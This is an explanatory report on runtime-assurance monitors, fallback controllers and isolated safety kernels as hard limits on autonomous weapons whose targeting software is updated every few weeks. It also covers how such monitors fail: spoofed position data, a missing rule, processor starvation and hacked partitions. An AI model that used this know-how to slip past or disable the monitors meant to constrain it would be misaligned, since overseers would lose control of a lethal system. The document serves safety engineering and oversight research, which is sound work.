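# Runtime assurance and hard-coded limits as safeguards for frequently updated autonomous weapons

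## Why weapons that change every few weeks need limits that do not

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons existed before the current wave of artificial intelligence, but the Russia–Ukraine war has added small, cheap drones whose makers rewrite the guidance and recognition software during the fighting, faster than any test range or legal office could examine each new version from scratch. One proposed answer is to let that software keep changing but set hard limits on where the weapon may go, how long it may search and what it may attack. These limits are designed to hold regardless of how the updated software behaves. Aircraft engineers use a related method called runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-checked monitor tracks a complicated component and overrides it before it breaks a stated rule.

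### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition is essentially the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and it depends mostly on the word "select". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) explains that selection separates an autonomous weapon from one that only delivers force against a target a person has already picked.

The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed, finds a vehicle and steers the drone into it. The drone does not select targets itself, and if jamming cuts the radio link it will probably miss.

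Terminal guidance is software that flies the last stretch of an attack. The pilot approaches a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even after the link is lost. United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* describes one such module, the Ukrainian TFL-1. Because a person still chooses the target, the Pentagon calls these weapons "semi-autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that this category covers weapons that engage only targets or specific target groups an operator has selected.

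The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. Although people chose the class of target, the weapon still meets the definition because it selects the individual radar itself. The chair of the Geneva talks on these weapons also recorded the understanding that limiting a weapon to a class of target does not exclude it from the definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

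A drone's category can depend on its design settings and operating procedure, not just its hardware. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves but, by the company's account in 2023, still waited for an operator's decision before attacking. A software update could therefore move a drone from one category to another overnight, with no visible change to the aircraft.

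Sources disagree about how many weapons are already autonomous. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Sources agree more about Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly helps with navigation, tracking and the final approach while people keep the decision to kill, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise describes AI there as mainly keeping a human in the loop. So most of the fast-changing software now flies on drones that are not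 autonomous weapons, though it supplies the parts from which autonomous weapons are made.

### Inside a small strike drone

A strike drone of this kind is built mostly from commercial parts. Its flight controller, a small circuit board, reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft stable and on course. On a manually flown drone, the pilot sends commands to the controller over a radio link. A parts list from the Kyiv Independent for one anti-aircraft FPV drone includes two separate links, a digital unit that sends video to the pilot and a receiver for control signals. Some drones replace both with a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

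A drone with onboard recognition or terminal guidance usually carries a second, more powerful board, the companion computer. It processes camera images (or, on other weapons, signals from a seeker such as the Harpy's radar receiver), locates the target and sends steering commands to the flight controller. The drone may navigate by satellite signals, by motion sensors or, when satellite signals fail, by matching the ground below against stored images. It also carries a warhead and a fuze, which sets off the explosive on impact or on command and should keep it safe until then.

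Some of these parts are updated more than others. KSE Institute singles out computer-vision target recognition, navigation without GPS and terminal guidance for investment, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists similar jobs as suited to machine learning. Most of that code runs on the companion computer. Camera firmware changes too. TechUkraine's *AI VISION* (2026) reports an update that gave existing reconnaissance cameras new modes for fog, twilight and deep shadow without physical modification. Radio settings and flight-controller firmware also change. The explosive has no software, and the fuze on a cheap drone is often little more than a switch and a circuit.

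A drone's mission software is its guidance, navigation and perception code. On a weapon that searches for targets by itself, this software determines where the weapon flies and what it hits. It is therefore the part most able to kill the wrong people, and it also changes most often.

### How often the software changes

The most specific figure for update frequency comes from DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed ground robots. A company representative said that it updates the robots' software every few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026), citing Business Insider. DevDroid sends the updates remotely, and they take minutes. Charter97 (2026), relaying the same reporting, reports that major hardware modifications come every six months. If "every few weeks" means every three weeks, each hardware version runs eight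 or nine software versions.

That claim comes from a manufacturer describing its own ground vehicle. The evidence for flying drones is less specific. United24 Media reports that units can install a TFL-1 update in minutes, but this does not show how often updates arrive. A Defense Daily commentary, *Lessons from Ukraine battlefield drone innovation redefines modern defense*, says that systems at the front must receive updates "within days", but does not distinguish software updates from hardware changes. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles that shrank from years to weeks or even days, but the claim covers Ukrainian defence, industry and government together.

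It is even harder to tell how often Russian software changes. Kryzhanivska (2025), in the newsletter *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reported Russian drone innovations every week in December 2025. Her examples were mostly equipment: Starlink terminals on Molniya drones, larger payloads on the long-range Shahed types, and modems and cameras that let a crew steer a Shahed at the end of its flight. None of these accounts gives an update interval for Russian code. "Every few weeks" is a fair working figure for Ukrainian software, but it rests on one company's word and a good deal of indirect evidence.

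The reasons for the pace of change are better documented than the pace itself. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how each side adapted to the other. Russia answered Ukraine's early camera drones with truck-mounted jammers. During 2023, jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms, and signals intelligence identified the frequencies drones used. Fibre-optic drones got round jamming in 2024, and machine learning offered another way round it in 2025. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

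The gains from autonomy are large enough that neither army will readily give them up. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach and engage their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The study attributes perception software's particular need for updates to the enemy's changing camouflage and decoys, because a recognition model loses accuracy without fresh battlefield data.

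Simply slowing the updates down would carry its own risks. An old recognition model may be more dangerous to civilians than a new one, because the battlefield no longer looks like the images the model was trained on. Rapid updating also fixes faults, within minutes according to DevDroid.

### What an update does to the evidence

Test results describe the version that engineers tested. Suppose a drone flies $n$ realistic trials and never attacks a wrong object. If its true chance of doing so on each trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, roughly

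$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the weapon errs less than once in a thousand attacks takes about 3,000 trials without an error. With a new version every three weeks, testers would have to run about 140 trials a day, and they would finish just as the next version replaced the one they had tested. Even then, the result would hold only if the trials resembled combat conditions, which the enemy keeps changing.

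Some test results remain valid after an update. If engineers change only the radio's frequency settings, last month's tests of the camera software should still count, unless the two interact in a way nobody anticipated. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes an unexpected interaction that testing had missed, in which the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Retraining a recognition model is riskier because it adjusts values throughout the neural network. A version that has learned to see through new camouflage may misidentify objects the old version got right, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the code.

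Scharre also reports that conventional code has an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rate, a program of a million lines contains 100 to 500 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software, which had about 500,000 lines, to zero, but this took teams of engineers and a great deal of labour. A few rules about position, time and target class could fit in a far smaller program that hardly ever changes, so engineers could plausibly check them that thoroughly, but they could not do the same for a perception system that is replaced every few weeks.

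### One fault, many weapons

Scharre is mainly concerned with what happens after a fault goes undetected. He separates the probability of failure from its consequences, which he measures by "damage potential," the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the speed of attack, the ammunition aboard, the area the weapon can reach and the time before anyone intervenes.

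He compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. If both had the same seeker with the same defect, each would mistake some friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place its crew chose, and the object would have to lie within the seeker's narrow view during that time. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to encounter the wrong object. Shortening the search or shrinking the area therefore reduces the harm even if nobody knows the defect exists. This is the strongest argument for hard limits on software that nobody has had time to understand.

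A flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon that runs the same software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. In a hypothetical operation, each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking a wrong target. If the failures are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is one, and more than five would occur in about one in 1,700 such operations. If a single shared fault causes all the failures, the expected number is still one, but on average every drone attacks a wrong target in one of every 1,000 operations and none do in the other 999.

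Reality lies between those extremes, because a fault needs something to trigger it. A model that mistakes one kind of tractor for an armoured vehicle in low sun will cause harm only where that tractor and that light occur together. Scharre's worst case also involves a reusable aircraft that keeps attacking until it runs out of missiles, whereas a single-use drone can hit at most one wrong target. With cheap drones, the number of possible wrong strikes is therefore limited by the size of the fleet. The argument also extrapolates from software, aircraft and nuclear plants, and no measured failure rate for autonomous weapons supports it.

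Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and this variety offers some protection because a bug in one maker's code may not exist in another's. Shared modules are reducing that protection. A single Pentagon contract worth $50 million covers 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine, Euromaidan Press reported in *FT*. DevDroid now offers other manufacturers of ground robots a common control system, which its chief executive called "essentially an operating system" in Haladei (2025), *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones*.

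### Which limits, and when they act

The available limits follow from Scharre's list. A geofence limits the area, using a boundary on a map that triggers a set action when the weapon reaches or nears it. A time limit restricts how long the weapon can search, and a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism can enforce it. A target-class whitelist restricts attack to listed types of object, such as radars or armoured vehicles. A fallback rule sets what the weapon does when a monitor predicts a violation: turn back, circle, land or destroy itself. Together the limits define a behavioural envelope, the full set of states and actions allowed to the weapon, within which the mission software is unrestricted.

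These safeguards act at different moments, and it is easy to credit one with what another does. A monitor that turns a drone around short of a boundary prevents it from crossing. A whitelist check that keeps the fuze unarmed prevents a strike, at least when the check identifies the object correctly. A 20-minute self-destruct timer cuts the search short but does not prevent a strike before the time runs out. A log of software versions and sensor data does not stop an attack, but investigators can use it to learn which version was running and which other drones need grounding before they repeat the mistake.

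## Runtime assurance: a verified monitor and a fallback controller

The usual mechanism for enforcing a hard limit is the simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s with three parts: an unverified controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a verified monitor that decides which of the two steers. On a strike drone, the mission software would be the unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why the method has spread. One that closely fits the drone war is that engineers want to update complex software quickly without repeating a costly verification.

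### What each part receives and outputs

The mission software receives all the data on board, including camera images, position, speed and battery charge. It outputs a proposed command, such as a heading and a throttle setting for the next fraction of a second.

The fallback controller needs little input, often just position and velocity. It can perform only a few maneuvers (braking, turning away, climbing), and it computes its command continuously so that one is ready when needed. The monitor receives the vehicle's state and the proposed command, predicts where that command would take the vehicle, and sends either the proposed command or the fallback's command to the motors.

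Designers must also decide when the mission software gets control back. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a reset by an operator. A permanent latch has some appeal on a weapon, because software that has just tried to leave its permitted area may well be faulty. But it would also end a good mission after a single bad position reading.

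### The safe set and why the proof works

Let $x$ be the vehicle's state, meaning its position, velocity and anything else the limits refer to. Let $A$ be the set of allowed states, meaning those that break no limit at that moment. The goal is to keep $x$ in $A$, but a monitor that checks only whether $x$ is in $A$ will react too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in $A$ because it has not hit the wall, but it cannot brake in time.

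The monitor therefore works with a smaller set, $S$, the safe set. A state belongs to $S$ if the fallback controller, taking over right now, would keep the vehicle inside $A$ from then on. Write $F(x,u)$ for the state that follows when the vehicle is in state $x$ and executes command $u$, and $u_b(x)$ for the fallback's command. The switching rule is

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } F(x,u) \in S \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

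The safety proof is short:

1. The vehicle starts in $S$.
2. Suppose it is in $S$ at some later step. If the monitor passes the proposed command, the next state is in $S$, because that was the condition for passing it.
3. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts. The fallback can keep the vehicle in $A$ indefinitely from any state in $S$, so the state it reaches next has the same property and is also in $S$.
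4. The vehicle is therefore in $S$ at every step, and every state in $S$ is allowed.

No step of the proof depends on how the mission software chose $u$. The proof holds whether $u$ came from a neural network, a random number generator, or an enemy who had taken over the companion computer. Replacing the mission software every three weeks therefore doesn't change the proof.

NASA researchers have checked an argument of this kind by machine. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a general simplex rule in a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. Their version treats the untrusted controller as a black box. It assumes only that no more than a time $\tau$ passes between the monitor's checks, not that the monitor watches continuously.

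The theorem does not guarantee that the weapon will be useful, since a monitor that rejected every command would satisfy it. Designers also want $S$ to be as large as possible, so that the fallback intervenes only when necessary.

### Handing over 75 metres early

Suppose a drone flies straight at a boundary at $v = 25$ m/s. The monitor and motors together take $t = 0.5$ s to react, and the fallback can brake at $a = 5$ m/s². The drone covers $vt$ before braking begins and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so the handover must come at a distance of at least

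$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 \text{ m}.$$

Speed matters most because it enters as a square. At 35 m/s the same drone needs 140 m.

A fixed-wing drone cannot brake to a halt, so its fallback has to be a turn. In a level turn at bank angle $\varphi$ the radius is $v^2/(g\tan\varphi)$, about 110 m at 25 m/s and 30 degrees. A drone heading directly at a straight boundary needs one full radius to turn parallel to it. Adding the 12.5 m travelled during the delay gives 123 m, and rolling into the bank would add more. In one of Slagel and colleagues' three worked examples, an untrusted controller flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circle, and a trusted turning manoeuvre takes over in a ring around it.

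Another of their examples shows the price of checking at intervals. Two drones approach head-on, each at up to $V$, and must stay a distance $D$ apart. The fallback slides one of them sideways with acceleration $a$, which takes $\sqrt{2D/a}$ to open the required gap. The manoeuvre must therefore start while the drones are still more than

$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{a}}\right)$$

apart. With $V = 25$ m/s, $D = 20$ m, $a = 5$ m/s² and half a second between checks, that is about 186 m, of which the half-second accounts for 25 m.

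### Three variants

**Control barrier functions** replace the abrupt switch with a gradual correction. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that measures the remaining margin, positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Every command must then satisfy

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The first two terms add up to the rate at which the margin changes. $L_f h$ is the part that would occur without any command, and $L_g h\,u$ is the part due to the command. The function $\alpha$ increases with the margin and equals zero when the margin does. The margin is therefore allowed to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. An onboard optimiser picks the permitted command closest to the one the mission software proposed.

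For the braking drone, a suitable margin at distance $d$ from the boundary is $h = 2ad - v^2$. If we ignore the reaction delay and take the simplest choice, $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, then at 25 m/s the inequality rules out further acceleration at 87.5 m, requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 75 m, and requires the full 5 m/s² at 62.5 m. The mission software keeps partial control until full braking is required. But the monitor has to solve an optimisation problem many times a second, and somebody has to find a valid $h$. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding $h$ the main difficulty for complicated vehicles.

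**Black-box simplex** avoids the need to verify the fallback controller in advance, which can be very hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the fallback's plans in flight instead. At each step, the mission software proposes a command, and the fallback builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. The monitor simulates the whole plan to check that it is safe. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. As long as the first plan is safe, the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow, because the monitor only replaces a stored plan with one that has passed.

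They tested the design in two simulations in which both controllers could issue unsafe commands. In one, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach opposite points. The monitor fell back on stored plans ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum of 1.7.

The other simulation used F-16s. Its fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones, and the researchers applied them to more aircraft at once than the networks were designed to handle. With three aircraft and no monitor, two passed within 175 feet of each other. When the monitor checked the networks' plans against a 1,500-foot limit, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor, every pair stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

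Half a foot of clearance between fighters is meaningful only in a simulation, where the monitor predicts with the same equations that move the aircraft. Computing time is also a concern. The laptop simulated one F-16 at about 55 times real speed, and the system chose a new strategy every two seconds. If the laptop simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it can look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second interval, which is probably too little for a plan that must run until all of them are flying apart. Faster code would help, and the robots' checks took only about two milliseconds even with uncertainty included. But Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, a later version of the work, that the design is a poor fit for systems whose checks often time out.

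**Component contracts** are used for vehicles that have several controllers, each with its own fallback. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If navigation guarantees $p$, and mission planning guarantees $q$ when $p$ holds, then together they guarantee $q$.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) used such contracts in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* to prove that a ground rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle. When the battery falls below a threshold, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. The navigation component's fallback guarantees this but its ordinary controller does not, so the planner and the navigation component have to switch to their fallbacks together. If they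 switched independently, the rover could be stranded even though each component's safety device had been verified separately.

A drone's "return home" rule has the same weakness, and wind can make it worse. A drone that cruises at 20 m/s covers the ground at 28 m/s with an 8 m/s tailwind, but at only 12 m/s when it flies back against that wind. If it flies out for ten minutes, it needs about 23 minutes to return.

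### The F-16 record

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in 2014. In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the "unverified controller". The system continually predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

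In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount.

Before that, Auto GCAS went through a long test campaign, for which Air Combat Command reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failure. By the $3/n$ rule, the true failure rate under test conditions could still be as high as about 0.18 percent per pull-up. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that the system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft in service by June 2023. Before the system arrived, 87 F-16s and 69 lives had been lost since 1979 because pilots flew working aircraft into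 the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is roughly two deaths a year, and the system has saved about one and a half lives a year since it arrived, which suggests that it prevents a large share of these crashes.

The size of that share is less certain. Before fielding, officials hoped to cut the risk by 98 percent, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* still states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such deaths. Confirming this would require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent as well as its saves. The US Navy still finds the record persuasive. It will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

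The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots might switch off a system that interfered. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

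Only some of this carries over to weapons. A fixed rule can protect an aircraft for years from a controller whose behaviour nobody can predict. But the system rarely has to act, because pilots seldom fly at the ground by mistake. Faulty mission software might reach a boundary on every flight. The ground also stays where the map shows it, while a front line can move after it is mapped.

### What breaks the guarantee

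**A wrong vehicle model.** The proof relies on $F$ correctly predicting what the vehicle will do. Suppose the drone from the earlier example carries a heavier warhead and can brake at only 4 m/s². It hands over at 75 m as designed, crosses the boundary at 11 m/s and stops almost 16 m beyond it. The standard remedy is to assume the worst within stated bounds on wind, weight and battery condition, which requires larger buffers and leaves less usable space. Hardware changes are therefore a bigger problem for this method than software updates. A new recognition model doesn't change the envelope, but a new battery or warhead requires measuring the braking distance again.

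The monitor acts on measured position, so bad sensor input can make it enforce the wrong boundary. If spoofed satellite signals shift a drone's measured position by 200 m, the enforced boundary will also be off by 200 m, and the drone could cross the real one without the monitor detecting a violation.

Auto GCAS's requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a sensor or other subsystem that it depends on has failed. That is reasonable with a pilot in the cockpit, but on an autonomous weapon it would leave control with the software that the monitor is meant to restrain. Lost or contradictory position data would have to trigger the fallback instead.

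Limits that depend on recognising objects are harder still. A monitor can check position, speed and elapsed time with simple instruments, but to check whether an object is a tank it needs a classifier much like the one it is checking, and the proof does not cover that classifier's errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which a simplex design forms the last layer of protection around learned components. It notes that errors from sensor noise, and from scenes unlike the training data, carry through to the description of the world that later stages receive. It proposes that perception software report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when its operating assumptions fail. This helps a monitor only if the reported uncertainty is reliable.

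The switch to the fallback controller can come too late. A weapon moving at 25 m/s travels another 2.5 m for every tenth of a second of delay. If the monitor shares a processor with a recognition model that suddenly uses all the computing power, the delay may exceed what the designers allowed for. This is one reason to run the monitor on separate hardware.

The monitor protects only the set $A$ it was given, so it can miss violations of any limit left out of $A$. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator. They injected faults into a car's high-level commands, so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or took routes it could no longer finish. A conventional simplex monitor, which watched for collisions and similar dangers, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. Mission success was 0.44,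 the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted breaches of the mission rules raised success to 0.73 and cut restricted-zone violations from an average of 0.31 per run to 0.15.

A drone with excellent crash protection may therefore still fly into a village. Even the monitor built to prevent violations left about half of them in place, so adding a rule to the list does not ensure that it is enforced.

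Safety rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same moment. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may pull up first and cross the fence as it climbs. An integrated monitor can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it takes more work to build and verify. Castrejon quotes Hobbs as saying that combining such safety systems is one of the biggest challenges in the field.

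### What counts as safe for a munition

The proof also assumes that the fallback controller can put the vehicle somewhere safe. For a car this can be the roadside. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place, and that fast fixed-wing aircraft could circle without crossing paths until a person steps in. American test aircraft with experimental autonomy have a better option. Castrejon reports that a human pilot takes control when the software leaves its permitted envelope. In the newest trials, described in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026), AI-capable F-16s fly with a human on the loop, meaning a person who supervises and can intervene.

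A strike drone beyond radio contact has no pilot to take over, and it can circle or hover only briefly before its battery runs out. The definition of $S$ requires the fallback to keep every limit from now on, so the designer has to choose whether the fallback ends the flight on the ground or in an explosion.

Landing is the obvious fallback for an ordinary drone, but an armed drone that lands leaves a live warhead on the ground, where civilians or a clearance team may find it, or the enemy may recover the weapon and study its software. Returning to the launch point brings the warhead back to the soldiers who launched it, and the battery may run out on the way. A deliberate crash may have the same effect as an attack, since many fuzes fire on impact. Exploding in mid-air leaves less behind, but fragments fall on anyone below, and the self-destruct mechanism may fail.

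Leaving the warhead unarmed is a fallback that avoids most of these dangers. It is available if the limit is that the warhead must never detonate outside the permitted area, and the fuze stays safe until the monitor has confirmed the position and any other conditions for attack. This fallback needs no braking distance, battery or landing site, and the warhead can remain unarmed indefinitely if the fuze works as designed. The drone can still injure someone seriously, since a 3 kg aircraft flying at 25 m/s carries about 940 joules, but it does far less damage than an exploding warhead. Someone also has to dispose of the explosive afterwards.

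The difficult period begins once the fuze has armed. A designer can shorten it by arming the fuze as late as possible, or by fitting one that can return to its safe state, though this is difficult with the simple fuzes on cheap drones. While the fuze is armed, the least harmful way to end the flight depends on what is below, and choosing it means weighing harm to the drone's own side, to civilians and to whoever later finds the wreck. Hobbs and colleagues mention work on minimising a damage function when a collision has become inevitable. Such a method could make the choice, but a person would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

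A monitor simple enough to verify could probably hold only a short list of ways to end a flight. An unarmed drone would turn back and land. An armed drone still over the permitted area would detonate at a place within it, chosen before launch because it was expected to be empty. There is no good option for an armed drone that has already crossed the boundary, so the fallback controller has to take over while the drone still has room to turn or stop.

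## Separating the safety kernel from the software that is updated

The simplex proof covers any mission software that can only propose commands. The proof no longer holds if an update can overwrite the stored boundary, use up the monitor's processor time or falsify the position the monitor reads. The monitor, the fallback controller, the switch and the limits therefore belong in a safety kernel, the small, rarely changed set of hardware and software that enforces the hard limits. The kernel's protection depends mostly on what it shares with the mission software.

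### A setting in the same program

The simplest design stores the limit as a setting in the autopilot program. *SAFEGUARD*, by NASA engineers Young, Dill and colleagues, reports that geofences on commercial drones typically run on the autopilot's own processor and operating system. *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (Stevens and Atkins, 2016) describes the same arrangement. A faulty update can then corrupt the limit, the code that checks it and the position estimate, so one bug could both steer the drone towards a boundary and disable the check.

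Locking the setting helps protect it from a careless operator. ArduPilot's *Security*, the security guide for a widely used open-source flight stack, explains that a manufacturer can mark a setting read-only in a file of default values. But a new firmware version can come with a new file that leaves the setting unlocked.

Settings can also be unsafe in combination, even when each passes its own range check. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in PX4, another open-source flight stack, where the maximum rotation rate can itself be changed from the ground. A value well inside its permitted range can crash the drone if certain other settings are high.

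### Partitions on one processor

An operating system can run the safety kernel and the mission software as separate processes, each with its own memory. A container also restricts which files, devices and network connections a group of processes can reach, but those processes still share the host's operating system. A virtual machine gives the mission software its own operating system. All three methods make it much harder for an update to write into the safety kernel's memory, but they do less to stop the update from slowing the safety kernel down.

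Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested this kind of separation on a quadcopter controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small four-core computer. They put a full-featured autopilot in a container with one core to itself and ran a simple safety controller outside it. In flight, they started a program in the container that did nothing but read and write a large block of memory. The program could not reach the safety controller's data or cores, but all four cores share one path to main memory, and the program used so much of its capacity that the drone drifted and crashed. When they capped the memory traffic from each core, the drone wobbled but recovered.

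They also flooded the link between the two sides with messages and, in another flight, shut down the container's autopilot. Both times the monitor switched to the safety controller. The container used almost no processor time, whereas an emulated virtual machine cut the processor's idle time from 95–99 percent to 77–86 percent. The researchers ran ordinary Linux as the host system in place of a verified operating system, because no autopilot hardware then worked with one.

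Processor time needs its own protection. Suppose several tasks share a processor, and those that repeat more often take precedence. If task $i$ needs at most $C_i$ of computing time in every period $T_i$, all of them will always finish on time if

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i} \le 0.69.$$

Suppose flight control needs 0.8 ms of processor time in every 4 ms, a target tracker needs 5 ms in every 20 ms, and the monitor needs 10 ms in every 50 ms. Together they need 65 percent of the processor's time, so the monitor gets its 10 ms. If an update triples the tracker's computing time, the total rises to 115 percent. Flight control and the tracker then take 95 percent of the processor's time, which leaves the monitor 2.5 ms of the 10 ms it needs.

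The operating system can protect the monitor by giving the tracker a time budget and pausing it when the budget runs out, but the tracker's own command is then late. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno therefore reserve a little extra time for verified code that issues a simple safe command, such as hovering, just before the deadline. When they tried this on a small indoor drone, their own safety check overran because it used a solver with no guaranteed maximum running time. When the solver took too long, the hover command kept the drone inside its fence.

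### seL4 and the Unmanned Little Bird

A partition is only as reliable as the operating system that enforces it, and Linux has far too much code to prove correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a machine-checked proof that this code meets its specification. Two further theorems, which matter for updates, show that whatever a component does, it can never gain more access than the system's access policy allows, and it cannot modify data that the policy puts out of its reach.

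The main test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional hackers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer in stages. They first moved all the software into one virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split it into several virtual machines with restricted communication between them. Finally, they replaced the communication, encryption and mission-management parts with small programs that did not need Linux. They left the camera software on Linux, in a virtual machine they expected to have vulnerabilities.

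In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while hackers attacked its mission computer with rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. The hackers had all the code and documentation, and full administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The test resembles the worst update a hard limit could face, in which hostile code has complete control of its own partition.

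Cofer (2018) reports that the team had first developed the method on a modified commercial quadcopter. DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack that quadcopter. They failed, according to a post on the seL4 mailing list by Gernot (2021), who was on the defending side.

The access theorems cover only what a component can modify. A badly updated program could still hog the path to memory, as in the Raspberry Pi test, and slow other programs without violating the theorems. A compromised camera partition can also send false data through its permitted link. On the Little Bird, the mission manager checked this data before using it.

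A correctly formatted message from an authorised sender can do harm too. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a command to open a drone's parachute while it is climbing. They ran ArduPilot and PX4 on seL4 in simulation and added a monitor that checked each message against rules about the drone's state. The monitor detected all three kinds of attack they had designed it for, adding a few milliseconds of delay and using tens of megabytes of memory.

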